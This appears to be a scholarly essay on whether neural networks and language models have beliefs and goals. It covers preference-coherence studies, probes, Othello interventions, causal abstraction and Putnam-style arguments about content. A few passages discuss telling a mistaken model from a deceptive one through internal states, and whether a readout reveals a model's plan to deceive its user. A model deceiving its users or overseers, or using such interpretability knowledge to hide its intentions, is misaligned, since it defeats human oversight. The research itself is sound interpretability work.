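Maurice's excuse is reasonable, but we could invent an excuse for anybody. Three outcomes form three pairs, and there are eight ways to choose one outcome from each pair, six of which are transitive. If we describe each outcome partly by what the chooser turned down, there are six outcomes and none of them appears in two pairs, so all eight ways of choosing are transitive. This resembles a reward function that rewards whatever a policy does. Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other, which is another normative assumption. Someone interpreting a network should at least decide what counts as the same outcome before collecting the network's choices.

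### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika and colleagues carried out the largest early test of whether language models' preferences are coherent. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their method gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and predicts that the model will choose *x* over *y* with probability

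Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) ÷ √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ converts its input to a probability using the normal distribution. If *x* is better than *y* by 1 on average and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time.

The largest models' preferences formed a cycle like Maurice's in less than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. If a model had chosen between each pair at random, a quarter of the sets would have formed one. Larger models also gave lotteries values closer to their expected utilities. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

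Later models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports fitting utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject.

These numbers are good evidence that the models' answers form a ranking, but many things besides desires produce rankings. A system that always chose the outcome with the longer description would rarely produce a cycle. A model might also rank outcomes by how much it expects people to like them, in which case the ranking would reflect a belief about people. To show that a ranking expresses what the model wants, we need to connect it to what the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* then uses the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments,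 and its subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap".

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) draws the same distinction between stated preferences and those a model reveals by choosing among real tasks. It argues that even a detailed hypothetical case doesn't test revealed preferences unless the model could plausibly think it faces the choice. It also cites two other studies from 2026. Yamin and colleagues found that models' revealed preferences were only moderately coherent, and Huang and colleagues found that different models stated nearly the same values but often behaved otherwise.

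The most widely discussed of Mazeika and colleagues' results concerned the value of human lives. From GPT-4o's choices they calculated that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a repetition of the comparison with the same countries and two rating scales, one of which had a neutral midpoint. A hierarchy of countries appeared when the researchers removed the midpoint. A defender could reply that an indifferent model forced to choose would pick each country about half the time, so forcing a choice shouldn't create a preference. But this assumes that the model breaks ties at random. If it breaks them by some consistent habit, the method will record the habit as a small difference in value, and the calculation of exchange rates can turn a small difference into a large ratio of lives. (The researchers assumed that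 utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, so equal steps in utility multiply the number.)

Deployment context also matters. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing it changed how models ranked countries, and describes a further experiment that fits separate utilities in each context. If the rankings differ a great deal between contexts, it is more informative to ascribe goals to the model in a given context and check whether they are stable there. Treating "lives saved, according to a medical assistant" and "lives saved, according to a news writer" as different outcomes would protect the claim that the model has a single utility function, but, like Maurice's excuse, it would make that claim compatible with any results. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which concerns preferences that models report on behalf of a person, warns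 that even a set of answers that passes every test shows only that utilities fit those items and those prompts.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also treats stability as the main issue. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but that desires also require a robust disposition to act. A chatbot has this disposition only if what it writes is stable enough to be best explained as promoting some goal. They find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive. Games are a better test than questions about parrots because a player has to keep pursuing the same goal while adapting to its opponent's moves.

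### Goals inside the network

Mazeika and colleagues took a first step towards extending probes from beliefs to goals, which Chalmers saw no obvious way to do. They fitted utilities to a model's choices between outcomes, then trained simple probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations as it read a description of that outcome. As models got larger, the probes became almost as accurate at predicting choices as the fitted utilities were. The activations of large models therefore contain the information needed to predict what the models will say they prefer.

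This doesn't show that the probes had found the models' goals. A model that only predicted text would also benefit from representing how desirable an outcome is, because people write differently about winning a prize and losing a leg. A probe for utility could be detecting this representation, just as the probes in the film review experiment detected Alice's opinion. One could check by having the model predict the choices of a character who enjoys what most people dislike. If the state that the probe detects follows the character's tastes, it is part of the model's understanding of whoever it is describing. If it continues to follow the model's own choices, it is a better candidate for a goal.

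Another approach, which MacDermott and colleagues propose, is to apply their measure to the inside of a network. They would consider goals that concern the network's hidden states as well as the outside world, and test which best predicts its actions. A weakness of behavioural measures is that two goals that predict the same actions in familiar situations may predict different actions in new ones, as Rohin Shah feared. They expect that understanding the network's algorithm would help, because someone who knew which outcomes the algorithm evaluates might be able to tell in advance which goal the network would follow. They call this an ambitious programme in its infancy, and they did not try it on a network themselves.

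## The causal role of a state inside the network

An interpreter who sees only behaviour can explain any policy by many combinations of beliefs and goals. Researchers who have a network's files can also read one of its internal states, change it, and see how the rest of the network responds. If a state means that there is a black disc on e4, it should appear when e4 is black, and the network should then choose moves that suit a black disc there. Most easily made ascriptions seem bound to fail such a test. But the test is weakened by the need to translate the network's numbers into discs and squares first, because with a sufficiently elaborate translation researchers can find almost anything.

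### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

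She takes the conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. She aims to make explanations testable. Suppose a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. We can't test this explanation until we know what would count as the model treating a word as a verb.

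To test for information, researchers train a probe. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*),

where H(*Z*) measures our uncertainty about the property before we see the activations, and H(*Z* | *h*) measures what remains afterwards. If a square is equally likely to be black, white or empty, our uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. A probe with an average error of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 1.38 bits about the square.

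Information alone is a weak condition for ascribing beliefs. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prisms that distort her vision, who reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her internal state depends on what is in front of her as closely as anyone else's does, so a measure of information cannot show that she is mistaken.

To test for use, Harding would remove the information about the property and see whether the system does worse at the task. The removal must not change anything else. In the verb-agreement test, for example, erasing the information about singular and plural may also disrupt the model's analysis of which words go together, and that could be what causes the verb errors.

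Another difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The edit must make the property harder to read for every probe that might plausibly resemble them, without changing the results of probes for other properties. She says it is an open problem which probes are plausible.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers find a case where the system fails and a state seems to be wrong about the property, then correct the state. If the system then does better, the wrong state helps to explain the failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop this condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. That may be right for representation in general, but the condition is hard to give up for belief, because a state that could never be wrong would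 be like the thermostat switch, which by definition carries only true information.

### Changing a disc

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the Othello network, an eight-layer network of the type used for language models. The researchers trained it on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of moves, with one symbol for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and no description of the board. In games it had not seen, its top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained another network without any games that began with one particular move out of the four possible opening moves. That network's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

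They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes weighted sums of the activations and picks the condition with the highest sum. A two-layer probe is a small neural network itself, so it can detect more complicated patterns. These are the lowest error rates that each type reached at any layer:

| Network probed | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
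| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The information condition requires little, because even the untrained network meets it. A probe of that network does better than always answering "empty", which would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time, so the activations preserve some information about the board. They may preserve all of it, because the moves determine the board. If the activations still distinguish every list of moves, a powerful enough probe could work out every disc. Training made the discs easier for a small probe to work out.

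To test whether the network used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues held the trained probe fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output differed in one square. This reverses the usual training procedure, which adjusts the probe to give the right answer from fixed activations. They had to repeat the adjustment at several successive layers, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier in the game, which still reflect the original board.

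Suppose Black opens at f5. White can then legally play d6, f4 or f6. If the disc on e4 were white instead of black, White's legal moves would be c6, d6, e6, f6 and g6. So if the network uses its state for e4, changing that state from black to white should make it stop predicting f4 and start predicting c6, e6 and g6. Li and colleagues made changes of this kind and compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits could control the predictions, which is good evidence that the network uses the states the probe found.

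The evidence is especially strong because the probe was trained to identify discs, not the network's predictions. If the edit had changed only the probe's output, there would be no reason to expect the network to produce exactly the moves that a white disc on e4 would allow. The evidence is also more informative than Harding's removal test, which requires only that the damaged network perform worse.

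The Othello work gives less direct support for the third condition. Li and colleagues made correct states incorrect, whereas Harding's test would start with an incorrect state. The network trained on championship games could provide test cases, since its preferred move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. Suppose it predicts an illegal move in a position where the probe reports a white disc on e4, but the disc is black. If changing the state to represent a black disc removes the illegal prediction, we can say that the network was mistaken about e4. If the change has no effect, the probe may have misread the network's state.

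### Black or mine

About 47 per cent of squares are occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would be wrong on about 23.5 per cent of squares. The linear probes did little better, as if they could detect the discs but not their colours.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which examines the same network, explains why. The network encodes discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour. Suppose one number is +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and another is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of the two numbers can separate the cases where their product is +1 from those where it is −1, so a linear probe can detect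 whether a disc is *mine* but not whether it is *black*. A two-layer probe can combine the numbers and detects both properties.

"There is a black disc on e4" may therefore be a loose translation of the network's state. "There is one of my discs on e4" is closer, if we allow the network a "my". Both readings pass the information test, and on any single turn they also predict the same effects when researchers flip the disc. To separate them, we can make the same edit on Black's turns and on White's. If it makes the network treat e4 as black on Black's turns and as white on White's, the state marks whose disc it is. (The network could still work out the colour by combining this state with its record of whose turn it is.)

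### Matching a network to an algorithm

The disc on e4 is one variable among many, and a fuller account of the network would show how all its variables fit together. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), a world model is ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. For example, updating the board and then translating it into the network's states should give the same result as translating the board first and then letting the network update those states. Causal abstraction extends this requirement to interventions.

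*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The correct answer is therefore "yes" for a pair of circles and a pair of stars, and also for a circle with a star and a smiling face with a frowning one. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not succeeded.

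A simple circuit solves it. Let *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and *A*₄ stand for the four objects, each with the value 0 or 1.

- *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, and 0 otherwise.
- *B*₂ is 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄, and 0 otherwise.
- *C*, the answer, is 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, and 0 otherwise.

An intervention holds one of these variables at a value we choose, regardless of its inputs. If the first pair matches and the second doesn't, *B*₁ is 1, *B*₂ is 0 and the answer is 0. If we then hold *B*₂ at 1, the answer becomes 1.

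Let *L* be the network and *H* the circuit, and write Run for the complete set of values that each takes when we run it. Geiger and colleagues require a translation τ of the network's states into the circuit's states, and a translation ω of interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit, such that

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(ᵢ))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we make the matching intervention on the circuit and run that. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if the two sides always agree.

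Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that meets this condition neuron by neuron. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), which are equal only if the first two inputs match. Together these units correspond to *B*₁, and another two correspond to *B*₂. If we run the network on inputs whose second pair doesn't match, but give the second two units the values they have when that pair matches, the output changes as the circuit predicts. Researchers call this copying of values between runs an interchange intervention.

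When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the task, they could not find separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons. They could separate the comparisons after rotating the space of activations, which let a variable correspond to a direction involving many neurons instead of to a few neurons of its own. The function that re-expresses the activations in this way is called an alignment map. To train one, researchers choose a type of map, use it to split the activations into parts, swap a part between two runs, and adjust the map until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The percentage of matching answers on new swaps is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

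If the circuit is a good abstraction of a network, the network's states can get their contents from their places in the circuit. Suppose we already know that two of the inputs stand for faces and that the output stands for "yes" or "no". The state that corresponds to *B*₂ then represents that the faces have the same expression. It carries information about the faces, and the network uses it.

Whether the network can also misrepresent its input depends on which algorithm we use to describe the network. Suppose it treats one particular pair of unmatched faces as matched, and so gives a wrong answer. We naturally say that it has misrepresented those faces. But an algorithm whose variable means "the faces match, or they are that particular pair" fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to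 require us to prefer some less accurate algorithms, perhaps because they are simpler or because the network tends to correct its departures from them.

### Rocks, walls and programs

Philosophers recognized the danger in such translations long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that practically any physical object runs any program of a simple kind. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B. The atoms in a rock are never arranged exactly the same way twice, so we can define "A" as their arrangements during the first, third and fifth seconds, and "B" as their arrangements during the second, fourth and sixth. The rock then goes through the program's states in the right order. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor, since some pattern of molecular movements in it must have the right structure.

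Chalmers replied that going through a program's sequence of states is not enough to run it. The program also determines what would have happened from other states, which Putnam's definition of "A" leaves out. A program's states usually have parts as well, and Chalmers required the object to have a separate part for each one, with the same causal relations among them. To run the circuit for comparing pairs, an object would need a part that stands for *B*₂, depends only on *A*₃ and *A*₄, and affects *C* as *B*₂ does, and hardly any rock has such a part.

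Alignment maps make the requirement less strict because they let us redefine the parts. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which one part compares the first pair and another computes the answer directly from all four inputs. No part compares the second pair, but that pair matches exactly when the two parts have the same value, so we can define *B*₂ as "the two parts agree". (We used a similar redefinition to interpret a state about one disc as being about whether two discs match.) With this definition, the circuit is equivalent to the original, and every intervention on the original has a counterpart in this one.

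But the counterparts are strange. In the original circuit, we can make the first pair count as unmatched by holding *B*₁ at 0. In the new one, the part that compares the first pair doesn't affect the answer, so holding it at 0 isn't enough. We would also have to rewire the part that computes the answer so that it used only the second pair and reversed the result. Few people would say the new circuit solves the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the two results.

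### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is completely general. If there is no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. They restrict the interventions to values that some input could really produce, as researchers usually do in practice, and make five assumptions:

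1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with all finite strings of text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some settings of the activations lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with something to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

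These are mild assumptions for a language model that has learned its task. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if its activations are real numbers of unlimited precision.

The proof encodes the whole input in every part of the translation. Suppose the map gives each input a code and turns each layer's activations into two copies of that code, so input 17 becomes (17, 17) and input 42 becomes (42, 42). We can interpret the first number as *B*₁ because the code identifies the input, which determines whether its first pair matches. We could interpret the same number as any other variable, since the code determines them all.

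A researcher swaps the first number from input 42 into the run on input 17, giving (42, 17). No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map's builder can translate it back into any activations. The builder works out what the algorithm would output if *B*₁ came from input 42 and everything else from input 17. If the output is "no", the builder chooses activations that make the network output "no". Infinitely many activations do this, so every combination can have its own. Every swap then has exactly the predicted effect, because the map contains a table of the algorithm's outputs.

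Geiger and colleagues point out that this theorem resembles theorems that competent agents must contain world models. Like the theorem about choices among goals, it guarantees that we can extract a structure from the system, but it does not show that the system stores that structure in any recognisable form.

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some. They compared rotations with non-linear maps built from neural networks that can run in reverse. On the task of comparing two pairs, the accuracy of the rotations fell sharply at the third layer of a small trained network. The non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate at every layer, both for the algorithm that compares each pair and for one that has a variable only for the first comparison.

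The non-linear maps even worked on networks that could not do the tasks. For a network with random weights, the best of five maps was over 80 per cent accurate at comparing pairs. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since the network violates the fifth assumption. But every test included at least one intervention, so the map could always have supplied the answer that the network could not.

In a test on language models, the task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm with 100 per cent accuracy to untrained models with random weights.

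In another experiment, the researchers trained each network to use a known algorithm. If *P*, *Q* and *R* each say that some pair of inputs matches, then "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)" is equivalent to "*Q* and (*P* or *R*)". One network learned the algorithm for the first formula, which computes "*P* and *Q*" and "*Q* and *R*" separately. At the layer where the researchers had put these variables, a rotation fitted that algorithm perfectly and the algorithm for the second formula with only about 75 per cent accuracy. For a network trained on the second algorithm, a rotation fitted the second perfectly and the first with about 65 per cent accuracy. Non-linear maps fitted both algorithms almost equally well to both networks, so their fit did not show which algorithm each network had learned.

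### Which translations to allow

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, so that a weighted sum can extract it. The hypothesis is reasonable because each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so it can use information in this form directly. A rotation also can't store the table of answers that the proof requires.

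There are some known exceptions. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols can store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, and no linear map can separate the two. Large language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Each of these shapes needs more than one dimension, but a hypothesis about addition and scaling can allow for that. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and encodes non-linearly.

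A linear map can still be too flexible if there is too little data. Each layer of the Othello network has 512 activations per move, and a linear probe on 512 numbers can sort up to 513 typical examples into two groups in any way we choose. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network on the task, which suggests the maps had learned some of the task too.

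A bigger objection is that limiting which maps we allow assumes something about how networks encode things, which is what we wanted to find out. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss a variable that the network uses, but if we allow any map, we will find variables that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and think researchers must weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity case by case.

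Sutter and colleagues' own results suggest how a map's complexity might serve as evidence. One of their language models began to get the sentences about Juana and Kristi right after about 3,000 steps of training. An eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly even before training began, and continued to do so throughout. Maps with one or two layers did so only as training advanced, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. How simple a map can be and still work is therefore more informative than whether some map works. They share the intuition that this favours linear encoding, but admit that they can't justify it formally.

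Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition and require more of an explanation. On their view, if a network implements an algorithm in this minimal sense, we can in principle control the network through the algorithm's variables, but we may still learn little about the network from the algorithm. We usually want to know how the system will behave in cases we haven't examined, or after further training. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we say that she does it by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to be able to compare pairs of arrows. If she fails at that task, we should conclude that her internal state never represented sameness in general.

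An alignment map that depends on a lookup table will fail on new cases, because the table has no entries for them. When Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the model with random weights. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map was reasonably accurate. This is the best evidence so far that testing generalisation can show whether the network or the map is computing the algorithm.

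Geiger and colleagues are also reassured that the gerrymandered maps are hard to find, saying that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. In the pair-comparison task, this is true of only one of the three algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried, the one that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. The maps for the other two were learnable.

Success on new cases is not conclusive either. The maps that fitted random models had already succeeded on new sentences, as long as the names were familiar. A more powerful map might learn to compare names in general, and would then work on new names whatever network it was attached to. We can detect this by attaching the same type of map to an untrained network. If it does equally well there, its success does not depend on anything the trained network learned.

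Comparing a trained network with an untrained one needs care too, because a gap between them may reflect how accessible the information is rather than whether the network uses it. The two smallest language models never learned the task, and the algorithm fitted them less well after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the models' activations became concentrated in a few directions late in training, which made the information harder to reach through the map.

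The Othello experiment has a further safeguard because it used one kind of evidence to find the translation and another to test it. Li and colleagues trained their probes to recognise boards, then checked whether edits based on those probes changed the moves. Sutter and colleagues followed the usual method and used over a million interventions to train their maps to produce the answers that later counted as success. Nothing in the theorem suggests that a map trained only to recognise boards would also get the effects of interventions right. The claim about e4 is therefore better supported than it would be by a high interchange intervention accuracy alone.

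### Contents read out in words

Harding's conditions also apply to methods meant to describe in words what a model represents. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, shows only that the feature can affect what the model writes. To show that the model normally uses the feature, researchers would have to suppress it and find that the model got worse at questions about the bridge but not at questions about, say, the Eiffel Tower. To test for misrepresentation, they might look for a picture of another red bridge that activates the feature and that the model captions incorrectly, then check whether suppressing the feature corrects the caption.

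The probes that recover propositions such as *LivesIn(Alice, Laos)* do better, because swapping the components that link people to countries changes the model's answers. They also show why the third condition is useful. When a hidden instruction makes the model answer badly but the probes still find the right propositions, there may be no wrong state to correct. If the model represents that Alice lives in Laos but answers "Peru", the error is in how it uses that information. An observer who wants to distinguish a mistaken model from a deceptive one needs to know whether the error is in what the model represents or in how it uses it.

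In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues make a more ambitious claim. "Global workspace" is a term from psychology for a shared store of information that many mental processes can draw on. The claim is therefore about how the network uses information as well as what information it contains, and it implies that removing something from the workspace should affect many different tasks. A readout of the workspace could meet Harding's conditions for some contents and not for others. Dawlah and colleagues found little trace of roles in such a workspace, so the readout might represent *deceive*, *model* and *user* without representing that the model plans to deceive the user.

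Methods that turn activations into whole sentences face a version of the problem with alignment maps. If the decoder is itself a language model, it is a very powerful non-linear map that has already learned which sentences are likely. Given activations that encode only *doctor*, *nurse* and *treat*, it might well write "the doctor is treating the nurse's patient" because that sentence is likely. We could check for this by giving it activations from unlikely sentences, such as ones in which the nurse treats the doctor, and activations from an untrained network, for which it should produce no sensible description. If it passes, we could edit the activations until the decoder's sentence changes, and see whether the original model's behavior then fits the new sentence instead of the old one.

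## What ties a content to one state of affairs

These tests concern how a network's states relate to one another and to its inputs and outputs. Even if a decoder passed them all, the tests wouldn't settle whether a state is about nurses, about the word "nurse", or about what people tend to write about nurses. Requiring contents to recombine and to respect logic removed nearly all the rival assignments we counted, but some always remained. Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that such rival assignments would survive even if we knew which sentences were true in every possible situation.

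### Reshuffling three countries

Suppose a language is about only three things, Laos, Peru and Italy. It has a name for each of them and two predicates, "is landlocked" and "is larger than". Only Laos is landlocked. Peru is the largest of the three, and Italy is larger than Laos.

Now we reinterpret the language by replacing Laos with Peru, Peru with Italy, and Italy with Laos, both in what the names refer to and in what the predicates apply to:

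| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Laos" | Laos | Peru |
| "Peru" | Peru | Italy |
| "Italy" | Italy | Laos |
| "is landlocked" | Laos | Peru |
| "is larger than" | Peru–Italy, Peru–Laos, Italy–Laos | Italy–Laos, Italy–Peru, Laos–Peru |

"Laos is landlocked" is still true, because "Laos" now refers to Peru and "is landlocked" now applies to Peru. "Peru is larger than Italy" is still true, because "is larger than" now applies to the pair Italy–Laos. "Italy is landlocked" is still false, because "Italy" now refers to Laos and "is landlocked" no longer applies to Laos. Every simple sentence keeps its truth value in this way. So does every sentence built from simple ones with "not" and "and", because its truth value depends only on the truth values of its parts. "Something is larger than everything else" also stays true, though Italy now makes it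 true.

Putnam reshuffled separately in each possible world, so "Laos is landlocked" is true in exactly the same worlds on both interpretations. In any world, the new "is landlocked" applies to Peru if and only if Laos is landlocked there. If he had reshuffled only once, based on the actual world, the interpretations could differ in other worlds. For example, if Laos conquered a stretch of coast, the sentence would become false on the usual interpretation but stay true on the new one, since nothing would have happened to Peru.

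If a proposition is a set of worlds, Putnam's reshuffle therefore doesn't change any sentence's content. It changes only what the parts of the sentence refer to, which matters if propositions are structures built from concepts. But the set model has a similar problem, because we can reshuffle the worlds themselves, as we did with the four worlds for two Othello discs.

The mathematician Max Newman had made a related objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell thought we know little about the physical world except its structure, the pattern of relations among the things in it. Newman replied that if any list of pairs counts as a relation, a collection of things has every structure its size allows. For example, we could put Laos, a spoon and the number seven in order just by listing pairs. So if we learn only that some relation puts three things in order, we learn only that there are at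 least three things.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a real example, an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked for the direction of the 1. After a few examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, the model could also answer questions about south and west. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that it had a connected set of concepts for directions. But the model also adapted quickly when the experimenters rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual directions. Its structure for directions fitted both versions, and the examples in the prompt determined which way "north" pointed. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several sets of physical properties could share a structure, and that structure alone doesn't settle which of them a state refers to.

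One response, given in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), is that a correspondence between a model's states and the world grounds content only if the model uses it to perform a task successfully. This excludes the ordering of Laos, the spoon and the number seven, which no system uses. But success depends on something outside the structure, so we still need something besides structure to tie a content to one state of affairs.

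Putnam thought that adding an anchor wouldn't help. If we say that "Laos" refers to whatever causes people to use the word, we have only added another sentence, and we can also reshuffle what "causes" applies to. David Lewis replied in 1984 that the word must refer to what actually causes its use, not that a sentence about causes must come out true. I think Lewis was right. A researcher who checks whether a state responds to discs is examining the network, not adding a sentence to its language.

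### Correlation and its causes

The simplest way to tie a content to one state of affairs is by correlation with the world, so that an internal state means whatever causes it. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) explains the standard objection with Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her state means whatever causes it, and small foxes sometimes cause it, then it means "a cat or a small fox" and she has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The network that treated one pair of unmatched faces as matched raised the same problem. A state that means whatever causes it can never be wrong, so it fails Harding's third condition.

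We could exclude the fox that Joan saw in bad light by counting only causes in good conditions. This works only if we can define good conditions without mentioning what the state means. Defining them as the conditions in which only cats cause the state assumes that the state is about cats, which is what we were trying to explain.

Correlation also doesn't determine which link in a causal chain a state represents. A text-only model has never seen a cat, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's activations. They use this chain to answer sceptics who say that such a model has no connection with cats. The chain does connect the model with cats, but it also includes the writer's belief that a cat was there and the word "cat". All three are correlated with the model's state, so we need some other reason to say that the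 state represents the cat.

### What training selected

Teleosemantics, the view that content depends on biological or similar functions, aims to solve both problems. On the usual account, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that led to their selection. A heart too damaged to pump blood still has the function of pumping it. Likewise, a state can have the function of indicating cats and sometimes fail to do so. On this view, Joan's state means "cat", and the fox caused an error.

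In some versions, the content depends on the consumer, the system that responds to a signal. The chapter *Teleosemantics* uses the example of monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The truth condition of each call is the circumstance in which the response helps the monkeys survive, which for the first call is that a leopard is near. Inside a network, later layers are the consumers of states in earlier layers. The state for e4 would represent a black disc if later layers used it in a way that reduced errors during training when e4 was black.

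Training is plausibly a kind of selection, because it keeps weights that reduce error. Unlike evolution's mutations, training's adjustments aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this difference doesn't matter. The encyclopedia also describes a theory that functions can come from selection among connections in the brain.

A more serious difficulty is that selection can't distinguish between conditions that occurred together. Toads have a state that fires when a small, dark thing moves nearby, and toads with this state caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein follow the philosopher Karen Neander in saying the state represents small, dark, moving things. Others say it represents food. Both contents fit the history, because most of the small, dark, moving things that toads met were food. Likewise, two things may have occurred together in a network's training data, so that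 training favoured a state equally for tracking either one.

Requiring a history of selection also raises the Swampman objection. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a man who forms in a swamp by accident. If content requires such a history, he has no thoughts, even if he is exactly like someone who does. Similarly, a network's random starting weights could happen to match those of a trained network. Every probe and intervention would give the same results for both, but on this theory only the trained network would have contents. Researchers usually know how a network got its weights, so the case makes little difference in practice. But if the theory is right, internal evidence alone can never establish a content.

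### Natural properties and borrowed words

Lewis's answer to Putnam was that some properties are better candidates for being meant than others. On the new interpretation of our small language, whether "is landlocked" applies to Peru depends on whether Laos has a coast. The phrase then stands for a very unnatural property, so we should prefer the usual interpretation, on which it means having no coast. Naturalness in this sense depends on real similarities among things, not on what people find easy to describe.

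However, preferring natural properties doesn't help us choose between equally natural ones. The Othello network's games are lists of squares, without colours. If we swap black and white throughout, including in the rules about who starts, every list still describes a legal game. Nothing in the network's data or in the two colours themselves determines which player's discs are black, and the random games had no physical discs that could settle it. Naturalness may also favour the wrong content. The network represents whether the disc on e4 belongs to the player about to move, which is surely a less natural property than being black.

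People often refer to things they can't identify. Putnam pointed out in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community that included people who could tell them apart. Tyler Burge argued similarly in 1979 that someone who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about something else. A language model's words might get their reference in the same way. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) observes that a model is causally connected to the world only through earlier uses of language, but that people are connected to many of the things they talk about in the same way. Someone who has never been to Laos, for example, can still refer to it.

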